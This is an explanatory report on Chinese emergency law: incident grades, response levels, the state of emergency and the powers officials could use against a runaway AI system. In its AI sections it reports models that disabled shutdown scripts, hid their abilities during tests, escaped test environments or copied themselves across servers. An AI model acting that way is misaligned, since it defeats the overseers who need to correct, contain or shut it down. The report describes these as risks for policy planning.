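# From emergency response to a state of emergency in Chinese law, and where an AI crisis would fall

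## Ordinary emergency response and the legal regimes above it

Chinese law separates emergency response (应急响应), the ordinary regime for disasters, accidents, epidemics and public disorder, from four exceptional conditions: a state of emergency, martial law, national defence mobilization and a state of war. Governments at county level and above run emergency response, but only the highest organs of the state can put the other four into effect. The regime in force determines who gives orders and how far those orders may go. None of the five was designed specifically for artificial intelligence, so an AI crisis would have to fit categories written for events such as floods, riots and wars.

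The main statute for ordinary emergency response is the Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, National People's Congress, 2024). It dates from 2007, and the revised text took effect on 1 November 2024. Changhao (2024), in the *June 2024* issue of a newsletter on China's legislature, calls it the country's general emergency statute and traces the revision to COVID-19, though the changes apply to all kinds of emergencies.

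### The four kinds of incident and their grades

The law applies to an emergency incident (突发事件), meaning an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and needs emergency measures. Possible harm is enough, so a government need not wait for casualties. Article 2 recognises four kinds of incident, and the national emergency plan gives examples of each. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's central government, issued that plan jointly in February 2025 to replace one from 2005, and Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* reproduces its main contents. The four kinds are:

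- natural disasters, such as floods, droughts, earthquakes, landslides and forest fires
- accidents, which include industrial and transport accidents, nuclear accidents, oil spills and pollution, and also cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents
- public health incidents, such as epidemics, mass poisonings, unexplained illness in groups of people, and food or drug safety failures
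- social security incidents, which run from crime and terrorism to mass protest, ethnic and religious incidents, and financial or foreign-related shocks that unsettle markets or society.

"Social security" here translates 社会安全 and does not refer to pensions. Many English texts use "public security incidents" instead. The kinds also overlap. For example, an earthquake can damage a chemical plant, which then contaminates a water supply. The plan leaves officials to analyse such combinations case by case.

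Article 3 grades three of the four kinds of emergency (natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents) as especially major (特别重大), major (重大), relatively major (较大) or general (一般), according to the degree of social harm, the extent of the impact and similar factors. English translations of the same grade vary. The top grade is "especially serious" in the National People's Congress' English version of the statute, *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), and "particularly major" in some state media.

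The article sets no numerical thresholds. The State Council, or a department it designates, writes the standards for grading incidents such as floods and explosions. For epidemics and other health incidents, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025), a newer statute on public health emergencies, assigns that job to the State Council's health department, working with the disease control authority and others. Social security incidents are outside the common scale, and the plan leaves their grading to separate rules. The lack of a common scale for them matters because the statutory route to a state of emergency begins with an especially major incident.

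An incident's grade mainly determines which level of government directs the response. Under the plan that Xinhua published, the provincial Party committee and government in principle direct the response to an especially major or major incident, so even the top grade does not automatically take command away from a province. A city directs the response to a relatively major incident, and a county to a general one. Grades are first assessments, made while facts are still coming in, and officials must immediately report any incident that could grow into one of the top two grades, whatever its current grade. The central authorities can also step in. Article 19 puts the State Council, under the premier, in charge of deciding and arranging the response to especially major incidents, and the State Council can set up a national command to do so.

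### Response levels are a separate scale

After an incident, the government in charge activates an emergency response and picks a level for it, from Level I (the highest) to Level IV. The level describes how strongly the government has decided to react, and it is separate from the incident's grade, which describes the event itself. Because both scales have four steps and officials often use them together, it is easy to infer one from the other.

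The Emergency Response Law keeps them in different articles with different criteria. Article 71 bases the response level on the incident's nature, characteristics, reach and potential harm. Governments at county level and above, and their departments, must set the levels in their own emergency plans. For national-level responses, plans for particular hazards set the conditions for each level. The threshold for a Level I response can therefore be quite different for a flood and a nuclear accident, and a county's Level I response is not the same as a national one.

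An incident's grade and the response level can differ. Suppose that a fire at a chemical warehouse injures few people but burns a short distance from a city's reservoir. Officials might grade it as relatively major based on the harm so far, but still activate a high response level because chemicals could reach the reservoir if the tanks failed. Under the national plan, authorities are to raise the response level decisively for extreme events of low probability and high risk. They can also lower it as the danger recedes, without revising the grade.

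A third scale covers warnings. Local governments can issue a blue, yellow, orange or red alert before a foreseeable natural disaster, accident or public health incident. Red is Level I, but a red alert concerns something that has probably not happened yet.

State media sometimes confuse the response level with the incident grade. *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (Gong 2025), an explainer for the state broadcaster CGTN, correctly separates warnings from responses, but says that severity determines the response level and that the level determines who is in charge. Under the plan itself, command depends on the incident's grade and the government's capacity to cope, and the relevant hazard plan sets the response level. "Level I" in a news report therefore does not necessarily mean that the incident is especially major or that the central government has taken over.

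### The deciding bodies

Six bodies have a role in the legal regimes above ordinary emergency response, and most of their powers come from the National People's Congress's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018).

- The National People's Congress (NPC) is the national legislature, which meets in full once a year and decides questions of war and peace.
- The NPC Standing Committee is its permanent body, which legislates between the annual sessions and can decide on a state of emergency, on mobilization and, when the full congress is not sitting, on a state of war.
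- The State Council is the central government under the premier, and it can decide on a state of emergency for part of a province on its own authority.
- The President of the People's Republic proclaims a state of emergency or a state of war and issues mobilization orders, acting on decisions of the NPC or its Standing Committee.
- The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, which also take part in ordinary disaster relief on its orders and those of the State Council.
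- The Central National Security Commission is the Communist Party's coordinating body for national security.

The last of these has a different legal basis from the rest. Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015), the National Security Law, makes a "central national security leading body" responsible for decisions and coordination on national security, but does not name the commission. State organs nonetheless hold the formal power to declare a state of emergency. The NPC Standing Committee would probably not make that decision before the Party leadership had settled it, but this is an inference about how Chinese politics works. The Party's role in ordinary response is written into the 2025 plan, under which the Party's central leadership and the State Council together make the decisions on especially major incidents.

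### Five regimes compared

Two of the regimes, defence mobilization and a state of war, concern defence. The NPC Standing Committee adopted a revised National Defence Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Accounts that rely on the 2010 version are out of date. The broader National Defence Law covers mobilization and a state of war in the same chapter, as the English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows, but they are separate conditions with different triggers.

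| Regime | Governing law | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Emergency Response Law and the emergency plans under it | The government in charge of the incident, from the county up to the State Council | An emergency incident |
| State of emergency | Constitution; Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law | NPC Standing Committee for the whole country or a whole province; State Council for part of a province | An especially major incident whose harm ordinary measures cannot control |
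| Martial law | Martial Law of 1996 | The same division between the Standing Committee and the State Council | Turmoil, riot or serious disturbance that gravely endangers the state or public safety |
| National defence mobilization | Constitution; National Defence Law; National Defence Mobilization Law | NPC Standing Committee | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests |
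| State of war | Constitution; National Defence Law | NPC, or its Standing Committee when the NPC is not in session | An armed attack on China, or a treaty duty of common defence against aggression |

"Province" in the table includes the autonomous regions, such as Tibet, and the four cities that rank as provinces, such as Shanghai.

The regimes in the table have different triggers, so they are not successive levels of severity. An earthquake could kill a hundred thousand people without threatening China's sovereignty, and so give no ground for mobilization. A military threat from abroad could justify mobilization even if nothing inside the country met the definition of an emergency incident. If rioting broke out in a city, the 1996 law would let the State Council impose martial law there even if no government had first tried a Level I response. Each regime needs its own legal decision, so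 the NPC Standing Committee cannot move from a state of emergency to a state of war just because the emergency has worsened.

One of the boundaries, between ordinary response and a state of emergency, is roughly sequential, because Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law makes the inadequacy of ordinary measures part of the test for a state of emergency. Article 17 uses nearly the same wording for counties. When a county cannot eliminate or effectively control the serious harm from an incident, it must report upwards, and a higher government takes over. An uncontrolled incident therefore first moves up through the levels of government within ordinary response. The legal regime changes only if the Standing Committee or the State Council decides to change it.

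Martial law and a state of emergency are harder to distinguish, partly because the Constitution, until it was amended in March 2004, used "martial law" in the clauses that now say "state of emergency". The 1996 Martial Law remained in force after the amendment. Older writing on China may therefore use "martial law" for the whole constitutional power, but the term now properly refers to the narrower statute on disorder.

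Regimes can also operate at the same time. The April 2026 draft of the revised mobilization law, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), appears to allow for this. Under that draft, local governments would start emergency relief when a wartime disaster struck, and defence and emergency planners would coordinate their plans, specialist teams and supplies beforehand. China Daily lists a connection with emergency response mechanisms among the aims of the law as adopted. The same fire engines and warehouses can therefore serve both systems, so their use is poor evidence of which regime is in force.

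### Why Level I is easy to mistake for a state of emergency

The confusion comes partly from translation. Chinese has distinct terms for an emergency incident (突发事件), an emergency response (应急响应) and a state of emergency (紧急状态), but English translations use the word "emergency" for all three. A headline about a province "activating its highest-level emergency response" therefore sounds like a constitutional event. American usage adds to the confusion, because a governor who declares a state of emergency before a hurricane is doing something fairly routine. The nearest Chinese equivalent is activating an emergency response, which involves no declaration.

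The measures can also look alike. Under Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law, an ordinary response to a disaster, accident or epidemic can include sealing off dangerous places, restricting people's movement and suspending production. A cordon alone doesn't show which regime it was imposed under, so strict measures are weak evidence of a declaration.

Article 73 contains a single list of measures for all four response levels, so moving to Level I does not add a new class of statutory powers. A specific plan may reserve some steps for Level I, and a higher level will normally bring in more senior officials and more resources. By contrast, Articles 66 and 67 allow stronger precautions under orange and red alerts than under blue and yellow ones. A state of emergency permits extraordinary measures (非常措施), which rest on other laws or on separate rules from the NPC Standing Committee.

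The term "especially major" is probably the subtlest cause of confusion, because it is both the top grade of incident and the starting point of Article 103. An incident at that grade, met with a Level I response, satisfies only one part of the Article 103 test. The incident must also gravely threaten life and property, national security, public security, the environment or social order, ordinary measures must be unable to control the harm, and a competent body must decide that a state of emergency is necessary.

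The documents a government issues are a better guide to which regime applies than the measures it takes. When a government activates a response, Article 72 requires it to specify the matter, the level, the expected duration and the measures. It must file its orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at its own level, and under the national plan whoever started the response also ends it. A county can do all of this. The evidence of a state of emergency would be a decision by the NPC Standing Committee or the State Council that invokes the constitutional power and names the area it covers. The published text of the national plan goes only as high as a Level I response under a national command and contains no clause on a state of emergency.

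## How an AI incident enters China's emergency system

The national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of subjects for officials to monitor. Its list of emergency incidents does not include AI. Officials therefore classify an AI failure or attack by the harm it causes, most often as a cybersecurity or data incident, and handle it under ordinary emergency response. Since the plan was issued, Chinese authorities have published technical guidance for AI companies and increasingly emphasized keeping AI under human control. Neither the plan nor public accounts of the later documents give an AI-specific threshold for a state of emergency.

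### The harm determines the category

Section 3.2.1 of the national plan requires local authorities and central departments to improve their monitoring of a long list of subjects, so that they can catch early signs of an emergency incident and recommend warnings or countermeasures. The list runs from weather and earthquakes through infectious disease, food safety and unusual financial movements to network data security and AI security (人工智能安全). It also includes traffic conditions and the movement of people, so AI's inclusion is not by itself evidence that the drafters had a catastrophe in mind.

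Once an incident happens, the central department that coordinates the response depends on the kind of incident. The plan gives no AI examples, so the AI cases below are inferences from its general division of labour:

- If an AI system carries out a cyberattack or leaks data, the incident is an accident in the plan's terms. The Party's cyberspace office, which also operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), coordinates the response.
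- If AI software causes an explosion at a factory, the incident is a workplace accident under the Ministry of Emergency Management.
- If someone uses AI to design a pathogen and an outbreak follows, the incident is a public health matter under the National Health Commission. Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law gives specific laws on infectious disease priority over the general statute.
- If terrorists use AI to plan an attack, the incident is a social security incident under the Ministry of Public Security.

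The same technical fault can therefore reach different ministries. For example, a malfunctioning AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might delete a hospital's records or shut off the ventilation in a mine. The first would probably go to the cyberspace office and the second to the Ministry of Emergency Management.

An AI system that has escaped its developer's control but not yet damaged anything is harder to classify. It could still qualify as an emergency, because possible harm is enough. The cybersecurity category would fit if the system had broken into outside computers. If it had only kept running despite shutdown commands inside the developer's own data centre, no category in the plan would clearly fit, although officials could probably stretch "information security" to cover it.

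The developer or operator would usually learn of an AI incident first. Under the plan, the organisation where an incident occurs must act immediately to contain it and report truthfully to the local Party committee, the government or the relevant department. The report must cover the nature of the incident, the damage so far, the likely trend and the measures taken. Anyone else who learns of an incident should also report it, for instance by calling the police on 110.

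Some sectors have their own, more detailed plans. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents applies when data is tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, and the result harms national security, the public interest or the rights of people and organisations. Incidents fall into the usual four grades according to their effects on national security, companies' networks, production and the economy. The definition applies whatever technology is behind the incident, so if an AI agent stole a manufacturer's data, the ministry could presumably respond just as it would to a human hacker.

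### The 2025 guide for generative AI services

The most detailed procedures for AI come from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. It published an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI services on 22 September 2025, following a draft in December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls the guide the country's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI.

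The guide takes its classification of incidents from an existing national standard, GB/T 20986-2023, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, lists three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, data security incidents such as leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. The two counts are compatible because, according to the Lexis China article, these three types are only some of the guide's categories.

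A company rates an incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the social harm. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, "especially major". A mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the next level, "major".

The guide divides the company's work into four stages:

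1. Before an incident, the company sets up a response team, writes escalation procedures and runs drills.
2. It monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, along with system traffic, and uses automated alerts.
3. When an incident occurs, it classifies the incident, activates a response plan, contains the harm and reports to regulators. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model.
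4. Afterwards it audits what happened and updates its procedures.

"Escalation" here appears to mean passing a problem to more senior staff and then to regulators, not moving to another legal regime.

The guide and the Emergency Response Law both call their top level "especially major," so the two scales are easy to confuse. A company's own rating under the guide does not determine the incident's grade under the law, which officials would still have to assign.

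Information security incidents are classified as accidents, but if false AI-generated reports set off a bank run or a riot, officials could treat the result as a social security incident. Social security incidents have separate grading rules.

AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. China has since taken the same subject to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The industry ministry is among the Chinese bodies behind an August 2026 draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services (ITU, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management*, 2026).

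### Xi's call and the Five-Year Plan

Xi Jinping gave this work political backing at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Zhang and colleagues quote him as calling for China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The State Council then published a white paper on national security that promised tiered management and rapid response for new technologies such as AI. The work was already under way by then, since the national plan had appeared two months before Xi's speech and TC260's draft guide four months before it. But later documents closely repeat Xi's wording.

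One of these is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the plan promotes risk management throughout an AI system's life, including safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only specific dangers the plan names in this context are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. This short list is weak evidence about what the leadership fears, because five-year plans are broad and have to stay relevant for years. But it does suggest that the emergency response passage is a general instruction to build institutions, with the details left to others.

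Some of those institutions may still be missing. At the same annual political meetings in 2026, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed a mechanism for managing AI security emergencies across several departments, with regular drills. His proposal implies he thought the existing arrangements were inadequate, but it was an individual adviser's suggestion and did not create the mechanism.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

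Official concern about loss of control is much clearer in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week.

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the concern back to the first framework, from September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. In 2025 they added a principle of preventing loss of control and a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent.

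In version 3.0 this is principle 1.5. It calls for stronger prevention of risks such as AI agents running out of control, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. The term it uses for emergency response (应急响应) belongs to the ordinary regime, and the principle does not mention a state of emergency.

The section on risks is more concrete. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real external systems. It also warns that agents could launch cyberattacks on their own and, in severe cases, cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning. This gives loss of control a fairly clear way into the emergency system, as a cybersecurity incident.

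The framework also includes a commitment to research consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risk (灾难性风险), which implies that TC260 did not regard such guidelines as settled in September 2026.

Appendix 1 covers how to grade AI safety risks, which is separate from grading emergency incidents. Under principle 1.2, a system's risk grade depends on where it is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used, and the grade then helps to determine the safeguards. A high risk grade is a reason for precautions and does not show that an especially major incident has happened. A medical AI system in thousands of hospitals might have a high grade for years without causing an incident, while an obscure software tool with a low grade might help to bring down a power grid.

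### Legislation and legal force

China has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In its March 2026 work report, the NPC Standing Committee promised only to strengthen legislative research on AI, and AI Safety in China judged that a general law was not imminent. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation.

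Scholars have written their own drafts, including a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that Zhang and colleagues describe. It would require AI providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to set up systems to manage them. Expert drafts have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, so a clause in any autumn 2026 draft on moving from emergency response to a state of emergency would also be only a proposal.

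So far, the legislature has added AI provisions to existing laws. In October 2025, the NPC Standing Committee revised the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20 on AI, under which the state supports AI research and improves risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China found no new binding duties for developers in the article.

Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which also draws on Reuters, reports that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. These measures concern how companies control their products, well below the level of a constitutional decision.

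These documents differ widely in legal force. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council have ordered every region and department to carry out the national plan, and officials who fail to write emergency plans or hold drills can face sanctions. TC260's emergency guide has much less force. In the preface to a January 2026 draft guide in the same series, the committee's secretariat describes such guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. Zhang and colleagues describe the first two versions of the framework as non-binding, and the third, from the same committee, is presumably non-binding too.

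| Document | Legal force | How far up it goes |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Binding instructions to Party and government bodies, but not a statute | Level I response, if necessary under a national command |
| Xi's Politburo remarks, April 2025 | Political direction, with no legal force of their own | Emergency response, with no levels |
| TC260 emergency guide, September 2025 | Technical guidance for companies | An especially major incident at an AI service |
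| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, October 2025 | Statute, but with no new duties for developers | Risk monitoring and safety oversight |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National policy that guides budgets and regulation | Emergency response, in general terms |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy of three central departments | Blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Emergency response, plus research on catastrophic risk |

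TC260 is a technical committee, so it could not change the constitutional position. A threshold it wrote could guide the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council but could not bind them.

### Whether the preparations contemplate catastrophe

Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese authorities are already seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They point to the national plan, which lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious disease, and to TC260's framework, which covers the risks of loss of control and of AI being used to build weapons of mass destruction. Version 3.0 of the framework, published after their paper, strengthens the argument because its principles refer to risks to human survival as well as to catastrophic risk.

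China's national emergency plan includes AI security incidents in a list of subjects for monitoring. Its separate list of emergency incidents includes earthquakes and epidemics but not AI. The claim that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters therefore goes somewhat too far.

The operational documents are also much narrower than the statements of concern. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, concluding that current measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophe. For example, an early draft of TC260's basic security standard for generative AI, released in final form in April 2025, asked companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard's 31 risk categories cover content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual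 rights and the reliability of services.

Official responses have been similarly modest in practice. In early 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, regulators published security warnings and restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies.

The evidence suggests that Chinese authorities take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but that their detailed procedures are for content, data and cybersecurity incidents. These procedures could still help in a worse crisis. A company that has practised suspending a service and alerting regulators after a data leak would be better prepared to do the same if a model began attacking outside systems.

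Preparing for an AI catastrophe is also different from preparing for a state of emergency. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that this is consistent with the top tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief. That plan is part of ordinary emergency response, so an AI incident could meet their definition without leading to a state of emergency.

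The thresholds also have a different purpose. They recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to specific safeguards if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to a model once tests showed that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Crossing such a threshold would change what the company had to do, possibly long before any emergency, but would give the government no additional powers.

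Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law applies whatever the cause of an incident, so the state of emergency provisions cover AI even without an AI-specific threshold. The test for an AI crisis would be the same as for a flood or an epidemic.

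## What the government can do without declaring a state of emergency

Under ordinary emergency response, Chinese governments at county level and above can close premises, halt businesses, restrict people's movement, take over equipment and demand information. The Cybersecurity Law also allows restrictions on network communications in a region, and none of these measures requires declaring a state of emergency. Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law treats measures under other relevant laws, regulations and rules as ordinary ones, so a state of emergency would be possible only if officials found the cybersecurity powers inadequate too.

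None of the provisions below mentions AI, so applying them to a data centre, a model provider or a cloud network means inferring from general wording. Some of these inferences are much stronger than others.

| Power | Who can use it | Trigger | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of places, movement, equipment and business (Article 73) | The government leading the response | A natural disaster, accident or public health incident | No express right |
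| Control of sites, equipment and utilities (Article 74) | The government handling the incident | A social security incident | No express right |
| Economic measures (Article 75) | The State Council or a department it authorises | An incident that seriously disrupts the national economy | No express right |
| Requisition (Articles 12 and 76) | Governments at county level and above, and their departments | An urgent need in the response | Return of the property, and fair and reasonable compensation |
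| Compelled production and services (Article 76) | The government in charge and its departments | Necessity in the response | No express right |
| Demands for information (Article 83) | Governments at county level and above, and their departments | A need for the information in the response | None |
| Regional network restrictions (Cybersecurity Law, Article 60) | Authorities acting on a decision or approval of the State Council | A major social security incident | No express right |

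Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law requires every measure taken under the law to match the nature, degree and extent of the harm that the incident may cause. When several measures would work, officials must choose the one that best protects the rights of people and organisations, and adjust it as conditions change. For instance, officials would struggle to justify closing a whole data centre if disconnecting one group of servers would stop an attack.

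A company that disobeys a lawful order must first be told to comply, and under Article 98 it faces administrative penalties only if the consequences are serious. Police penalties or criminal charges can follow if the conduct also breaks other laws.

### Disasters, accidents and health incidents

Article 73 lists eleven kinds of measure, and most of them concern relief, such as rescuing people, repairing power lines and supplying food and medicine. Three are more coercive:

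- Officials can bring a source of danger under control, seal off dangerous places, control traffic, restrict people's movement and impose "closed management" (封闭管理), which means controlling who enters and leaves an area.
- They can ban or limit the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and halt business activities that might make the harm spread.
- They can organise people and companies to join the response, and require people with particular expertise to provide their services.

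The first two end with open phrases, "other control measures" and "other protective measures", so the list is not exhaustive.

This is the most likely basis for action against a malfunctioning AI system, because the national emergency plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents. Officials would not need to find a human attacker. In its published answers to reporters about its incident-reporting rules, which took effect in November 2025, the CAC defines a cybersecurity incident to include harm from software or hardware defects and faults. The harm must affect networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and must negatively affect the state, society or the economy.

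The power over equipment and facilities fits a data centre well. Officials could order the operator to disconnect or switch off servers. They could order a model provider to stop offering a service on the ground that its continued operation would spread the harm. They could probably also require the provider's engineers to help, since few outsiders would know how to shut the system down safely. All three are inferences, but they stay close to the wording of the law. It is less certain that a model itself counts as a "source of danger", a term that elsewhere in the law mostly refers to physical hazards.

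Article 73 applies once an incident has happened. Possible harm is enough for an event to qualify, so officials could argue that a model's escape from its developer's control already counts. They could also issue a warning, after which the national plan lets authorities seal off areas and suspend business, work, production and transport where necessary. To use the warning system, they would have to treat the AI failure as a foreseeable accident, but the system was plainly designed with storms and epidemics in mind.

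The law does not expressly entitle a business to compensation if officials close it under Article 73. Article 89 requires local governments to plan for relief and compensation afterwards, taking account of losses and the measures used, but it sets no amounts.

### The movement restrictions proposed in 2021

The 2021 draft of the revised Emergency Response Law included two movement restrictions, "restrict people's movement" and "closed management", and both became law. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) compares the 2021 and 2023 drafts with the final text. The clause containing both restrictions is identical in all three versions, and it appears in Article 72 of the 2021 draft and Article 73 of the final law.

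The restrictions were new to this statute. Tang Yijun, then the justice minister, told the NPC Standing Committee in December 2021 that the draft added them to improve the existing list of measures. He also said in the speech, which NPC Observer reproduces, that the revision was meant to write into law what had worked during the epidemic. By then, local governments had been locking down communities against COVID-19 for almost two years.

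The law does not define closed management or set a maximum area or duration for it. It also does not require approval from a higher government, so a county that is leading a response can impose it. The main legal check is the proportionality rule in Article 10. In an AI incident, closed management would help mostly with physical consequences, such as a chemical leak after an AI system had disabled a plant's controls, because confining people does little to contain software.

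### Social security incidents

Under Article 74, a government handling a social security incident can forcibly separate people engaged in violence, seal off roads and premises, check identity documents, and restrict activities in public places. It can also post extra guards at vulnerable institutions and set up temporary cordons near government offices, broadcasters and embassies.

The government can also take control of buildings, vehicles, equipment and facilities in a specified area, as well as the supply of fuel, gas, electricity and water. This is the clearest power in the law to cut off a data centre's electricity from outside. The last item allows other necessary measures, but only those that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council provide for.

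A cyberattack by an AI system would by default be classed as an accident, and Article 73, which covers accidents, does not mention control of the electricity supply. Officials could still order the operator to turn off its machines. If the operator refused or had lost control of the machines, officials could try to justify cutting the electricity as an "other protective measure". That argument is plausible, but an express power would give them a stronger legal basis.

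This gives officials a reason to reclassify a serious AI incident as a social security incident. They would have a good case if terrorists were using the system or if its attacks had caused panic or public disorder, but a poor one if a model had quietly copied itself across several companies' servers. If the two kinds of incident overlapped, officials might apply Article 73 to the technical failure and Article 74 to the unrest that followed.

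### Threats to the economy

When an incident seriously disrupts the normal running of the national economy, Article 75 lets the State Council, or a department it authorises, take "safeguarding, control and other necessary" emergency measures. The article does not list these measures but limits them by their purpose, which is to meet people's basic needs and minimise the incident's effects.

The article is broadly worded, and only the central authorities can use it. If AI agents brought down the payment system, for example, the State Council could probably require cloud companies to give banks priority for computing capacity, or suspend automated trading. Both examples are inferences. The article would be much harder to use against an AI system that was dangerous but had not yet affected the economy.

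### Requisition and compelled production

Requisition (征用) is the compulsory temporary use of someone else's property. Article 12 lets governments at county level and above, and their departments, requisition equipment, facilities, sites, vehicles and other property to meet an urgent need. They must return the property promptly after use or when the emergency work ends, and pay fair and reasonable compensation for its use and for any damage or loss. Officials who fail to return property or pay compensation can face disciplinary action under Article 95.

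The 2021 draft also allowed expropriation (征收), in which the state takes ownership permanently. The drafters had removed this power by December 2023, as Wei's comparison shows. The national plan nonetheless says that authorities may expropriate or requisition property "according to law" where necessary. Officials would therefore need a legal basis other than Article 12 to expropriate property.

The law contains no formula for compensating owners of requisitioned property. During the final review in June 2024, some legislators, departments, local governments and members of the public asked for detailed procedures, payment standards and return dates. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee replied that the draft already covered the essentials and that localities could work out the details, according to the reports on NPC Observer. A cloud company with requisitioned servers in two provinces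 could therefore face a different procedure and method of calculating payment in each.

A data centre fits these provisions well because it consists of sites, facilities and equipment. If a city's hospital systems failed, its government could presumably take over private servers and run the systems on those. Computing capacity rented through a cloud network is harder to classify because it is a service rather than something officials can take and give back.

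Article 76 also lets the government in charge require organisations that provide public services, such as medical care and transport, to supply those services. A large cloud provider might qualify, though the article does not name cloud or telecommunications companies. Under the same article, the government can require companies to produce and supply daily necessities and emergency relief goods, and it can ask other local governments for people, money or technical support.

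The power to compel production clearly covers bottled water, medicines and generators, and might cover replacement network equipment after an attack. Using it to order an AI company to build a new defensive model would be a considerable stretch. Local governments are also supposed to arrange supplies in advance by signing agreements under Article 46 with suitable companies, which must then deliver on demand. Wartime requisition falls under separate mobilization law.

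### Demands for information

Article 83 lets governments at county level and above, and their departments, require people and organisations to provide information needed for an emergency response. Recipients must comply unless another law provides otherwise. The 2021 draft did not expressly limit these demands to what was necessary. The 2023 draft limited them to the scope and extent necessary for officials' statutory duties, and the final law kept that wording.

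Officials must keep what they obtain strictly confidential and protect the freedom and secrecy of correspondence. Under Article 85, they can use personal information gathered for an emergency only for that purpose. They must destroy it afterwards, unless they need it as evidence or for an investigation and have assessed whether keeping it is lawful, necessary and secure.

The power would fairly clearly cover a model provider's system logs, a list of affected customers and a technical account of what went wrong. Some of that material should already exist, because Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant logs for at least six months (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Article 27 also requires operators to have an incident plan, activate it immediately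 when an incident occurs and report to the authorities.

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law also obliges network operators to give police and state security agencies technical support and assistance when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. An AI company that runs an online service is very likely a network operator, so these agencies could ask its engineers to trace what an agent had done. This duty applies even without an emergency incident.

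### Restricting networks in a region

Authorities can temporarily restrict network communications in a specified region with a decision or approval from the State Council. Older accounts cite this power as Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, but the amended law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the state-run news site Huanqiu, has different numbering. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* shows the old Article 40 becoming Article 42. The same two-article shift would make the old Article 58 the new Article 60.

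The power exists to protect national security and public order and to deal with a major social security incident. "Major" probably has its everyday meaning here, since social security incidents are outside the common grading scale. The measures must be temporary and confined to a specified region, but the article sets no maximum duration or area and does not require compensation for businesses that lose their connections. The best-known regional shutdown, in Xinjiang in 2009, predates the law.

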